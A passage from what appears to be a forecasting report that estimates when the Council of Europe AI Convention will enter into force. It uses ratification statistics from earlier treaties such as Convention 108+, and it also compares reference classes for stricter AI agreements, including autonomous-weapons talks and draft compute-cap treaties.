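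$$\frac{26}{46}\times\frac{24}{25}\times\frac{23}{24}\times\frac{22}{23}\approx 0.497$$

The Kaplan-Meier median is also about 3.6 years, because the share of signatories still waiting to ratify drops below half when Argentina ratifies. The median stays the same if Russia's record ends in March 2022, when the Council suspended it as a signatory. With only 46 signatories, the estimate is uncertain. If they were a random sample of similar signatories, the true median could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4 to 4.5 years.

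The same method gives the share of signatories still waiting at each anniversary of their signature.

| Years since signature | Ratifications so far | Share still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 89% |
| 2 | 12 | 74% |
| 3 | 19 | 59% |
| 4 | 26 | 43% |
| 5 | 31 | 32% |
| 6 | 33 | 27% |
| 7 | 34 | 25% |

#### Opening-day and later signatories

The 25 states that signed the protocol after its opening day had less time to ratify than the 21 that signed that day, yet far more of them ratified it.

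| | Signed on opening day | Signed later |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 21 | 25 |
| Ratified by July 2026 | 11 (52%) | 23 (92%) |
| Median lag of those that ratified | 2.8 years | 2.4 years |
| Median lag of all signatories | 6.4 years | 3.0 years |
| Median time from opening to ratification, all signatories | 6.4 years | 4.3 years |

If all signatories had been equally likely to ratify, a gap as wide as the one between 52 and 92 per cent would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. The states that ratified took similar lengths of time to do so in both groups, so the main difference is how many had not ratified.

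Many later signatories had probably made more progress towards ratification by the time they signed. Mauritius signed and ratified on the same day, Malta took four months, Albania and Serbia about six, and Croatia nine. These are the five shortest gaps between signing and ratification, and none of the five states signed on opening day. Preparing before signing shortens the gap without necessarily making ratification earlier, but the later signatories also ratified sooner, counting from the protocol's opening.

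Part of the gap comes from how the groups are defined. After opening day, a government with little interest in the protocol could choose not to sign, and nine parties to the original convention had not signed. Adding these nine to the later signatories gives 34 parties that did not sign on the first day, of which 23, or 68 per cent, had ratified. That is still more than 52 per cent, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

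The ten opening-day signatories that had not ratified were Belgium, the Czech Republic, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Russia, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Five of them are on Elsig and Milewicz's list of the keenest signers. Most of the ten apply the EU's data protection law, which may have made the protocol seem less urgent. That can't be the whole explanation, since Germany, France and Spain apply the same law and have ratified.

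#### The same states on other treaties

Slow national procedures do not explain the record of all ten states. A convention setting up a claims commission for Ukraine opened for signature on 16 December 2025, and 34 states and the EU signed it that day, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2025). Five of the ten states signed it then and soon ratified it.

| State | Claims convention: time from signature to ratification | Convention 108+: time since signature without ratifying, July 2026 |
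|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 5 months | 7.8 years |
| Latvia | 5 months | 7.8 years |
| Sweden | 6 months | 7.8 years |
| Norway | 9 months | 7.8 years |
| Netherlands | 9 months | 7.8 years |

In September 2026, Latvia also became the first member state to ratify the Council's convention on environmental crime, nine months after signing it (Council of Europe, 2026). These governments can ratify quickly when they consider a treaty urgent. All five had signed the claims convention on its opening day, so an opening-day signature isn't in itself a sign that ratification will be slow.

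How quickly a state ratified one treaty only weakly predicts how quickly it will ratify the next. Bosnia and Herzegovina took three years to ratify Convention 108+ but less than eleven months to ratify the AI Convention, which it did on 28 October 2026.

### How far one signature should move a forecast

Bayes' theorem shows how much new evidence should change a forecast. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that something will happen divided by the chance that it won't. If *R* means that a state will ratify and *E* is the new evidence, then

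$$\frac{P(R\mid E)}{P(\text{not }R\mid E)}=\frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not }R)}\times\frac{P(E\mid R)}{P(E\mid \text{not }R)}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how common the evidence is among states that will ratify with how common it is among those that won't. If the ratio is 1, the evidence should not change the forecast.

Convention 108+ illustrates the calculation. By July 2026, 34 of the 55 parties to the original convention had ratified the protocol and 21 had not, so the odds of ratification were 1.62, or a 62 per cent chance. Eleven of the 34 parties that had ratified (32 per cent) signed on opening day, compared with ten of the 21 that had not (48 per cent). Dividing the first share by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.68, which lowers the odds for an opening-day signatory to 1.1, or a 52 per cent chance. Of the parties that had ratified, 23 signed later, compared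 with two of those that had not, so a later signature has a likelihood ratio of 7.1 and raises the chance to 92 per cent.

The data are too few to distinguish the ratio of 0.68 from 1, so they don't establish that signing on the first day made a state less likely to ratify. In other treaties, most signatories do ratify eventually. The ratio of 7.1 is probably too high to apply to treaties in general, because it comes from a single treaty and includes states that signed when they were almost ready to ratify.

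#### From one state to the whole treaty

Suppose a treaty needs five ratifications within three years to meet a forecaster's deadline, and eleven states might ratify. If each has an independent 30 per cent chance of ratifying in time, the chance that at least five will do so is 21 per cent.

News about one state changes this figure only if that state's ratification would make the difference, which happens when exactly four of the other ten ratify. The chance of that is 20 per cent. So

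$$\text{change in the treaty's chance}=0.20\times\text{change in the state's chance}$$

The table applies both formulas to different kinds of news. The percentages in the second and third columns are assumptions, chosen to be more cautious than the figures from Convention 108+.

| News about one state | How often it occurs if the state will ratify in time | How often if it won't | Likelihood ratio | State's chance (was 30%) | Treaty's chance (was 21%) |
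|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs at an opening ceremony | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 34% | 22% |
| Signs, and has fast procedures | 60% | 15% | 4 | 63% | 28% |
| Puts a ratification bill before parliament | 70% | 10% | 7 | 75% | 30% |
| Ratifies | | | | 100% | 35% |

A ceremonial signature raises the forecast for the treaty by only about one percentage point, because states that won't ratify in time attend ceremonies almost as often as those that will. A signature is stronger evidence when it comes from a state with fast procedures. If such a state intends to ratify, little will stop it from doing so within three years, so it will rarely sign and then miss the deadline. A slow state may sign with the same intention and still be late.

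A bill before parliament is stronger evidence than a signature that a state will ratify, because it takes ministers' and officials' time, and a government with no plan to ratify has little reason to introduce one. It is still not conclusive, since START II never took effect even though both the American Senate and Russia's parliament approved it. Once a state has ratified, no doubt remains about whether it will.

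When a treaty needs many ratifications, any one state matters less. If it needs 40 from 96 states, one state's decision changes the outcome only if exactly 39 of the other 95 ratify, and the chance of that is never more than about 8 per cent. So even a ratification from a state that had seemed certain to stay out would raise the treaty's chance of entering into force by at most about eight percentage points, and a ceremonial signature would raise it by a fraction of a point.

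#### When states' decisions are linked

The calculation treats each state separately, but one state's ratification can be evidence about whether others will ratify. Suppose each of the eleven states has a 45 per cent chance of ratifying if the treaty is easy to ratify and a 15 per cent chance if it is hard, and the forecaster considers both cases equally likely. Each state's overall chance is still 30 per cent, and the treaty's chance of entering into force is 31 per cent.

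If a state that the forecaster chose in advance ratifies almost immediately, the chance that the treaty is easy rises from 50 to 75 per cent, because such a ratification is three times as likely for an easy treaty. The treaty's chance of five ratifications rises from 31 to 56 per cent, a gain of 25 points, compared with 14 when the states were independent. A first ratification can therefore deserve more weight than its contribution to the count, mainly because it is also evidence that the treaty is easy.

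The state has to be chosen in advance because, even if the treaty is hard, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one of the eleven states will ratify within three years. News that one of them has ratified is therefore much weaker evidence, unless it comes unusually early or from a state that shares the main obstacles facing the rest. The Council of Europe's protocol on electronic evidence, for example, had two ratifications within 15 months and then none for two and a half years.

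Links between states also mean that signatures from an opening-day ceremony should count together as roughly one piece of evidence, judged by whether turnout was higher or lower than usual for that kind of treaty. Treating 21 opening-day signatures as separate signs of an easy treaty, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would raise the odds 46-fold, even though the states attended the same event and many would have signed whether the treaty was easy or hard.

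#### The age of a signature

A signatory's chance of ratifying soon also changes with the time since it signed. By Kaplan-Meier estimates for Convention 108+, 26 per cent of signatories ratified within two years of signing. Of those still waiting after three years, 46 per cent ratified in the next two, perhaps because their legislation was by then well advanced. Of those still waiting after five years, only 21 per cent ratified in the next two.

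By July 2026, 11 of the protocol's 12 remaining signatories had gone more than seven years without ratifying, longer than any ratifying state had taken. The protocol's own record therefore provides no base rate for how likely these 11 are to supply the four ratifications it still needs.

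## A forecast for the Council of Europe AI Convention

By 5 December 2026, two and a quarter years after the AI Convention opened for signature, two of its 21 signatories had ratified it. It needs five ratifications to enter into force. The chance of this happening in 2027 is about 25 per cent, and the midpoint of the forecast is most likely late 2028.

### The terms and the signatories

The treaty, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius, aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party must apply it to AI systems used by public authorities and by companies acting for them. For other companies, a party can either apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which. The rules are general principles, such as transparency, accountability, equality and privacy. Parties must also have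 measures for assessing the risks of AI systems, give people whose rights are seriously affected a way to complain, and set up independent oversight. The treaty doesn't cover national defence, parties need not apply it to national security, and most research on systems not yet in use is exempt.

*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a report for a Berlin think tank, predicts that the treaty's exemptions for companies and national security will limit its effect. But the exemptions should also make ratification easier. The treaty allows only one reservation, for federal states, but its wording leaves governments so much choice that few would need another.

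The treaty must be ratified by five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. It then enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month wait. Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* gives the condition as five "states", but the treaty text says "signatories". The EU's ratification therefore counts towards the five, though not towards the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe.

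Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, on 23 October. Bosnia and Herzegovina became the second to ratify on 28 October.

| Position | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Ratified | European Union (15 May 2026), Bosnia and Herzegovina (28 October 2026) |
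| Council of Europe members that have not ratified | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
| Other states that have not ratified | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay |

The treaty needs three more ratifications, at least two of them from Council of Europe members. The calculations below assume that nobody else ratified in November or early December.

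### The base rate

Of the 46 earlier Council of Europe treaties, 33 were not yet in force when they were as old as the AI Convention is now. Of those 33, 15 (45 per cent) entered into force within the next year.

Narrower classes give similar estimates. Eighteen of the 21 standalone conventions were not yet in force at this age, and ten of those 18 entered into force in the next nine months. None of the ten technology treaties was in force at this age, but five were a year later.

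All these figures are probably too high for the AI Convention, because it still lacks three of the five ratifications it needs. Some of the treaties that entered into force soon after this age already had all their required ratifications and had only the last three months to wait. One of them was the convention on conditional access, which took 2.4 years to enter into force.

The protocol on electronic evidence is a less encouraging case. At the same age, it also had two of the five ratifications it needed, and more than two years later it still had only four.

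### Expected and actual ratifications

Applying the lognormal curve for environmental treaties to each signature date gives the number of ratifications to expect by 5 December 2026.

| Date of signature | Signatories | Years since signature | Share expected to have ratified | Expected ratifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | 10 | 2.25 | 42% | 4.23 |
| November 2024 to March 2025 | 5 | 1.7 to 2.1 | 30% to 39% | 1.66 |
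| May to September 2025 | 2 | 1.3 to 1.6 | 19% to 27% | 0.46 |
| December 2025 to June 2026 | 4 | 0.5 to 1.0 | 2% to 13% | 0.28 |
| Total | 21 | | | 6.63 |

The same calculation gives about six ratifications by late October. If 14 per cent of signatories never ratify, as seems to have happened with the environmental treaties, the December figure falls to 5.7. At that pace, the treaty would probably have met its condition for entry into force already.

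Two ratifications is well short of the 5.7 that the curve predicts. If the curve were right and states acted independently, the chance of two or fewer would be only about 4 per cent, so the signatories are probably slower than the curve predicts. The data alone give a hazard ratio of about 0.3 compared with the curve, but an estimate from two events is very uncertain. A ratio of 0.5 is a reasonable compromise between the data and the usual pace.

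The two ratifications also came from unusual signatories. The EU took 20 months even though its AI Act already covered most of the same subjects, while Bosnia and Herzegovina took less than 11. Their timing is weak evidence of how quickly Norway or Japan will ratify.

### Why no EU member state has signed

All 27 EU member states belong to the Council of Europe. If they could ratify separately, three ratifications would probably have been easy to get. None has signed, because the EU treats the convention as a matter for the Union alone.

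The Council of the European Union explained the legal reasoning in its decision of 21 April 2026. The EU's founding treaties give the Union exclusive power to conclude an international agreement that could affect its common rules or change their scope. The AI Convention largely overlaps with the AI Act and with EU laws on data protection, discrimination and product safety. The Council of the European Union therefore concluded that "only the Union should become a party". It had used the same words when it authorised signature in 2024, so EU governments knew from the start that they would not be joining separately.

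The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The vote covered the whole Union but produced only one of the five ratifications. If the EU and its member states had shared the relevant powers, the same support could have produced many more.

EU members might still join in one case. After the treaty enters into force, a conference of the parties will have twelve months to agree rules of procedure by consensus. The EU wants 27 votes, one for each member state. If it doesn't get them, the April decision calls on the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose that the member states join alongside the Union. When the EU was preparing to sign, the Commission promised only to consider "other appropriate courses of action".

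This could increase the number of parties later, but it can't help bring the treaty into force, because the conference won't exist until then. The dispute over votes is a real possibility. If only five parties had joined, the EU's 27 votes would outnumber those of the other four parties by almost seven to one, and those four would have good reason to object.

The missing member-state ratifications must therefore come from the 14 members in the table or from a new signatory. Of the Council's 19 members outside the EU, only Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not signed. Serbia is the most interesting of the four because it quickly ratified both the protocol on electronic evidence and Convention 108+.

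The treaty needs at least two more Council members to ratify it before it can enter into force, even if Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay all do. Countries that did not help draft the text can't count towards the threshold, because the Council can invite them to accede only after the treaty is in force.

### Progress in national capitals

The clearest recent evidence comes from a Council of Europe committee on new digital technologies, which met in Strasbourg in April 2026. Delegates from Moldova, Canada and Israel reported that they were still working to speed up ratification and adapt their national rules (Council of Europe's *Projet de rapport de réunion* (2026)). None of the three appears to have given a date. Officials told the committee that nearly a hundred activities had promoted the treaty since the last full meeting of the committee's predecessor. Four states had signed or were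 about to sign around that time, but the activities had not yet led any state to ratify.

#### Moldova and Ukraine

Moldova signed on the opening day. It is the most likely of the larger group to ratify next, since its government has said it is working on ratification. But Moldova took 3.3 years to ratify Convention 108+, and a similar delay here would put ratification at the end of 2027.

Ukraine signed the convention in May 2025 and needs its parliament's approval to ratify it (Ukrainian News Agency's *Ukraine joins Council of Europe convention on AI* (2025)). Work on the country's first AI law had only begun in June 2026, according to SUD.UA's *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine Will Have Its Own Legal Framework* (2026), but Ukraine could ratify before finishing that law. On signing, it declared that it would use "other appropriate measures" for private companies, which leaves it more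 freedom than applying the treaty's rules to them directly.

#### The United Kingdom

The British government signed on the opening day and has since avoided giving a ratification date. A speaker in Parliament asked for its plan in March 2025 (Hansard's *European Convention on Human Rights* (2025)). In February 2026 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked when the country would ratify, and Lord Leong replied for the government by listing the international bodies it works with (Hansard's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026)).

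When a peer asked again on 23 June, the minister answered that the convention creates no new human rights obligations and leaves each state broad discretion over how to implement it (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). If that is right, Britain would need little new law, and the delay has more to do with priorities than with legislative work. But the government has also written that "existing laws and measures will be enhanced" after ratification, which suggests some work remains.

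The government also faces outside pressure to ratify. ECNL, a group that campaigns on civil-society law, urged it to do so promptly in a submission to a parliamentary inquiry (*Innovation thrives when rights come first*, 2025). Such submissions are common and are weak evidence that a government will act.

#### Switzerland

Switzerland has the most detailed public timetable, and it is slow. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Justice's *Synthèse de la journée de travail participative du 27 octobre 2025*, the government signed in March 2025 and told the office to prepare a preliminary draft of the necessary legislation by the end of 2026. That draft is only for public consultation (Burkhalter, 2026, *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*). The government plans to amend laws sector by sector where possible, with general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection.

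In February 2026 a Swiss government advisory board discussed industry pledges, codes of ethics and technical standards as further ways to implement the treaty (Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026)). In July Albert Rösti, the minister who signed the treaty, said that international governance of AI was welcome if it was "minimal" (Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026)). At the end of October the government was still preparing the binding measures to implement the treaty (Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026)).

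After the consultation, the Swiss government still has to write a final bill and get it through both chambers of parliament. Switzerland is therefore very unlikely to ratify before the autumn of 2027, and 2029 seems more realistic. But its record, unlike Britain's, suggests that it will eventually ratify.

#### Norway, Iceland and Japan

Norway and Iceland signed on the opening day and Japan signed in February 2025, but none of the three had ratified by 23 October 2026. Norway has chosen the stricter option and will apply the treaty's principles to private companies. Iceland and Japan have not yet declared their choice and must do so by the time they ratify.

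Their records on other treaties are mixed. Norway was quick to ratify the claims convention for Ukraine but has still not ratified Convention 108+. Japan ratified the protocol on electronic evidence 15 months after signing it, but has already taken longer than that with the AI Convention. Norway and Iceland, along with Liechtenstein, adopt much of the EU's market legislation, so the AI Act may eventually supply most of the law they need, though they might wait for it before ratifying.

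#### The United States

The United States signed under President Biden and is very unlikely to ratify under the present administration. In June 2026 a British peer described the American position as a preference for leading the world in AI over regulating it internationally. The calculations below put the chance of US ratification by the end of 2030 at zero. The lack of US ratification has little effect on when the treaty enters into force, because the treaty doesn't require any particular country to ratify, but it matters a great deal for uptake.

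### Public forecasts

There appears to be no public forecasting question on when the AI Convention will enter into force. When the convention opened for signature, the Council's Secretary General, Marija Pejčinović Burić, hoped that ratifications would follow "quickly" (JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world's first global AI treaty for signature* (2024)). The first came 20 months later.

*Will 1 or more countries ratify the TAISC AI Treaty* is a play-money market on whether at least one country will ratify that treaty, a different proposed agreement, by the end of 2030. For the market to resolve yes, the depositary's records must show a ratification and not just a signature, but the treaty need not be in force.

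A forecast question on the AI Convention would need different terms, because one ratification has little effect on whether the treaty binds anyone. The question could be whether the Council of Europe's treaty office lists CETS 225 as in force on 31 December 2028. A question about the fifth ratification could have a different answer, because the fifth could come from a non-member and leave the treaty short of the three member states it needs. Even if the fifth ratification met that condition, the treaty would not take effect for at least three months.

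### The chance of entry into force in each year

If three states, including two Council members, ratified before the end of December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027, the earliest possible date. For the treaty to be in force by the end of any year, the condition must be met by 31 August of that year, because the rounding means later ratifications would take effect the next year.

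The chance that a waiting signatory ratifies by a given deadline is

$$1-\left(\frac{S(t+\Delta)}{S(t)}\right)^{h}\quad\text{where}\quad S(t)=1-0.86\,F(t)$$

Here *t* is the time since the state signed, *Δ* is the time left until the deadline, *F* is the lognormal curve, and *h* is the hazard ratio. The factor of 0.86 allows for signatories that never ratify. For a state that signed on the opening day, *S* is 0.636 now and will be 0.524 on 31 August 2027. With a hazard ratio of 0.5, such a state has a 9 per cent chance of ratifying by then.

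The other signatories have similar chances. Among the 14 Council members still waiting, there is a 13 per cent chance that at least three ratify by the deadline, which would be enough. There is a 24 per cent chance that exactly two do, and in that case the treaty also needs Canada, Israel, Japan or Uruguay. The chance of at least one of those four is 33 per cent. So

$$0.13+0.24\times0.33\approx0.21$$

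The same method gives the chances for later years and for other hazard ratios.

| In force by the end of | Usual pace (hazard ratio 1) | Half (0.5) | As slow as so far (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 60% | 21% | 7% |
| 2028 | 97% | 69% | 36% |
| 2029 | Over 99% | 90% | 62% |
| 2030 | Over 99% | 96% | 77% |

News from national capitals changes these figures only slightly. Raising Moldova's chance to 25 per cent and lowering Britain's to 4 and Switzerland's to 1 leaves the middle figure for 2027 at 21 per cent, because the changes cancel out. Raising Canada's and Israel's chances to 15 per cent each brings it to 23.

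The calculation has two main faults. Leaving out new signatories makes its figures slightly too low, and treating states' decisions as independent makes the later figures too high. If something common to many governments is holding them back, such as uncertainty about their own AI laws, more time will help less than the table implies. The records of the 46 older treaties already include such delays. Of the 33 that were not yet in force at the AI Convention's present age, 48 per cent were in force by their fourth anniversary and 67 per cent by their fifth, which for the AI Convention would be September 2028 and September 2029.

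The forecast for 2027 is slightly above the half-pace figure to account for new signatories and the higher base rate. The forecasts for later years fall between the half-pace and slow columns and give more weight to the older treaties.

| Year | Chance of entering into force that year | Chance of being in force by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0% | 0% |
| 2027 | 25% | 25% |
| 2028 | 30% | 55% |
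| 2029 | 15% | 70% |
| 2030 | 10% | 80% |
| After 2030, or never | 20% | |

These are rounded judgements, and someone who trusted the base rate more could defend 35 or 40 per cent for 2027. The next ratification would settle part of that disagreement. If a Council member ratified before the end of December 2026, the half-pace figure for 2027 would rise from 21 to about 46 per cent. If Canada or Japan ratified instead, the figure would rise only to about 37 per cent, because the treaty would still need two more Council members to ratify. Another signature would hardly change the figure, unless it came from a state ready to ratify almost at once.

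### How many states will join

Under the same three hazard ratios, about 13, eight or six of the present signatories would have ratified by the end of 2030, including the two that already have. New signatories and accessions would add a few more to the total. A reasonable central forecast is ten ratifications and accessions by then, with an 80 per cent chance that the total is between five and 16.

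| Outcome by the end of 2030 | Chance |
|---|---|
| At least ten ratifications and accessions | 50% |
| At least 20 | 5% |
| At least one of Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom has ratified | 75% |
| Any EU member state has joined separately | 5% |
| The United States has ratified | Under 2% |
| China has joined | Under 1% |

A count of parties will understate the treaty's reach in Europe, because the EU's single ratification covers 27 countries. Ten parties, counting the EU as one, could therefore mean that 36 countries are bound.

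The prospects outside Europe are harder to judge. The Global Public Policy Institute (2026) cites Convention 108+ and the Budapest Convention as evidence that Council of Europe treaties can spread around the world. Convention 108+ is weak evidence because it is not yet in force. The Budapest Convention is better evidence, but most of its growth outside Europe came through accession over two decades.

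The AI Convention's accession rules are also demanding. A country that did not help draft the treaty needs an invitation, which requires the consent of every party and a vote by the Council's Committee of Ministers. By April 2026, South Korea and Egypt had asked to observe the committee that promotes the treaty, and both had called the treaty a useful reference for their own policies. They are plausible early candidates, but neither can accede until the treaty is in force, and an invitation would take more time after that.

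The largest gap in membership will probably be among the countries where companies develop the most advanced AI. The United States has signed but is unlikely to ratify, and China took no part in the drafting. Even if both joined, they could choose how to deal with private developers, and the treaty would exempt defence and most research on AI systems before their release.

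## Which past treaties resemble stricter AI agreements

The Council of Europe's earlier treaties were a natural starting point for forecasting the AI Convention, which mostly applies existing human rights duties to AI. No group of past treaties is as obvious a match for an agreement to limit the training of AI systems or ban some autonomous weapons. Such an agreement would ask governments to give up something valuable while their rivals might keep it.

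### One proposal, several base rates

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, and invite other countries to join. The agreement would restrain two rivals, as the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow did. It would need inspectors, as the ban on chemical weapons does. It would impose costs on industry for a benefit that non-members share, as environmental treaties do.

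| Reference class | Median time to entry into force |
|---|---|
| Multilateral arms-control treaties | 1.7 years |
| Nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow | 2.2 years, counting two that never took effect |
| Multilateral arms-control treaties with international inspectors | 3.3 years |
| Environmental treaties | 4.4 years from adoption |

Any one case belongs to many classes, each with its own base rate, which philosophers call the reference class problem. In the 1940s, Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. But a narrow class that fits an AI limit has almost no statistics. Only three of the multilateral arms treaties rely on international inspectors, and none of them limits a technology that private companies are racing to improve.

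Forecasters can also choose the reference class that suits their view. An optimist can cite the Partial Test Ban, which took two months to enter into force, and a pessimist the Comprehensive Test Ban, which has not done so after more than 30 years. Choosing classes by features that plausibly cause delay, before looking at the treaties' dates, partly guards against this. Whose ratification a treaty needs, what those states must give up and whether they must admit inspectors all matter more than whether the treaty is about technology.

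### The outside view

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, two psychologists, argued in *Intuitive Prediction* (1979) that people forecast mainly from the details of the case in front of them and neglect how similar cases turned out. Kahneman later called these two approaches the inside view and the outside view. The 1979 paper recommends starting with the average of the reference class, *m*, and moving only part of the way towards one's intuitive estimate, *x*:

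$$\text{forecast}=m+r\,(x-m)$$

Here *r* ranges from 0, if intuition has no predictive value in that field, to 1, if intuition predicts perfectly. For example, a diplomat might expect a new Council of Europe treaty to take one year, although the 42 finished treaties took an average of 3.6 years. If *r* is 0.3, the corrected forecast is 2.8 years.

Kahneman's favourite example came from a team he joined in the 1970s to write a school curriculum in Israel. Its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months, but they took eight years. After they had made their estimates, Kahneman asked the team's curriculum expert how similar groups had done. The expert said that about 40 per cent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years.

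Experiments have found the same optimism. Buehler, Griffin and Ross, in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), asked students when they would finish their theses. On average, they predicted 34 days and took 56. Even when they assumed that everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted only 49 days.

Those results show that the inside view errs, but not that using base rates corrects the errors. The Good Judgment Project tested this more directly during a forecasting tournament on world politics run by an American intelligence research agency. It randomly assigned some of its forecasters to receive less than an hour of training, which included advice to look for comparable cases. Chang and colleagues found in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016) that the training improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent. Forecasters who mentioned comparable cases in their explanations also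 tended to be more accurate.

The training also covered other techniques, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to base rates. Most of the tournament's questions concerned events less than a year away, often with many precedents. The evidence supports starting from treaty history, but it is much weaker for a kind of agreement that nobody has made before.

### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without agreement to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states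 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

The conference did agree that a group of government experts should draft an "international instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the talks, called the result a significant step forward, while campaigners saw it as the lowest common denominator.

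If the text becomes a protocol to the convention, the closest precedents are the three protocols that governments added after 1983. Each entered into force six months after 20 states had consented to it.

| Protocol | Adopted | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding laser weapons | October 1995 | July 1998 | 2.8 years |
| Mines and booby traps (amended) | May 1996 | December 1998 | 2.6 years |
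| Explosive remnants of war | November 2003 | November 2006 | 3.0 years |

A protocol adopted in November 2028 would therefore take effect in the second half of 2031. The laser protocol is the best match, because it banned a weapon before armies had used it widely. But many armies want autonomous drones, unlike blinding lasers, which few wanted. Even with so little demand for the lasers, the United States did not consent to the protocol until January 2009, more than 13 years after its adoption.

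Twenty consents would be easy to find among 98 sympathetic states, but the convention's members must first adopt a protocol by consensus, so the United States or Russia can block it.

The supporters could instead pursue a separate treaty outside the convention, as earlier campaigners did. A review conference in May 1996 failed to ban anti-personnel mines, and a separate treaty banning them took effect two years and ten months later. Another conference, in November 2006, failed to agree on cluster munitions, and a separate ban took effect three years and eight months after that. If a new treaty took as long, counting from November 2026, it would take effect in September 2029 or the summer of 2030.

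This route is plausible because some of the same governments are involved. JURIST lists Austria, Ireland and Mexico among the seven states leading the push for a binding protocol, and all three helped lead the campaigns for the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. A ban reached this way would probably also share those treaties' main weakness, which is that the leading holders of the weapons did not join. Without the United States, Russia and China, it would leave out the countries best able to build autonomous weapons in large numbers.

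### Draft treaties on superintelligence

The most detailed published draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose to halt progress towards AI that could outthink humanity. Their agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than developers used for some leading models in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval.

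The draft's system could not operate as written unless both the United States and China joined, however many other countries ratified it. The two are the only initial members of its Executive Council, which acts by consensus and sets the budget. Inspectors from both must also give written approval for each training run between the two limits.

Scher and colleagues borrow near-universal membership from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, short-notice inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, and numerical limits from START I. They warn that a precedent shows that a mechanism is feasible, but not that it would work for AI.

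They also cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships and made the main naval powers scrap dozens of them. It is a good match for stricter AI agreements because it set limits below what rivals already had. All five signatories had to ratify it, and it took effect after 18 months. The treaties between Washington and Moscow took from just over four months to more than 16 years to take effect, and two never did.

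An agreement with inspections and chip controls would probably be among the slower treaties to ratify. Within 120 days of entry into force, each party would have to find every cluster of AI chips larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, or their equivalent, and move it to a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to many companies and universities. A careful government would want its laws and inventories ready before ratifying.

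Taiwan is a further difficulty, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China would not accept it as a party. Scher and colleagues suggest a separate arrangement, like the one that already lets international inspectors visit Taiwan's nuclear sites. Taiwan would then be an essential participant but never appear in the list of ratifications.

An earlier draft treaty, Miotti's (2023) *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, sets the same limit of 10²⁴ operations but would enter into force 60 days after any two states had ratified it. If 40 states signed it and ratified at the pace of the environmental treaties, the second would ratify after about eight months and the treaty would enter into force two months later, even if neither country had an AI industry.

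Miotti's draft treaty can more easily set a low condition for entry into force because it postpones the hardest part, which is creating an agency to verify compliance. Parties promise only to negotiate in good faith over that agency, so the treaty could be in force for years before the agency existed.

Exit terms may also affect how quickly governments ratify. A party to Scher and colleagues' agreement would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading data centre. He expects governments to prefer an agreement they can leave if their view of AI changes. A shorter notice period should therefore make ratification easier, but it also gives the remaining parties less protection.

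### China's AI organisation

In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). They include China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) adds Brazil and Serbia, and counts ten African signatories. Neither report lists the United States as a signatory.

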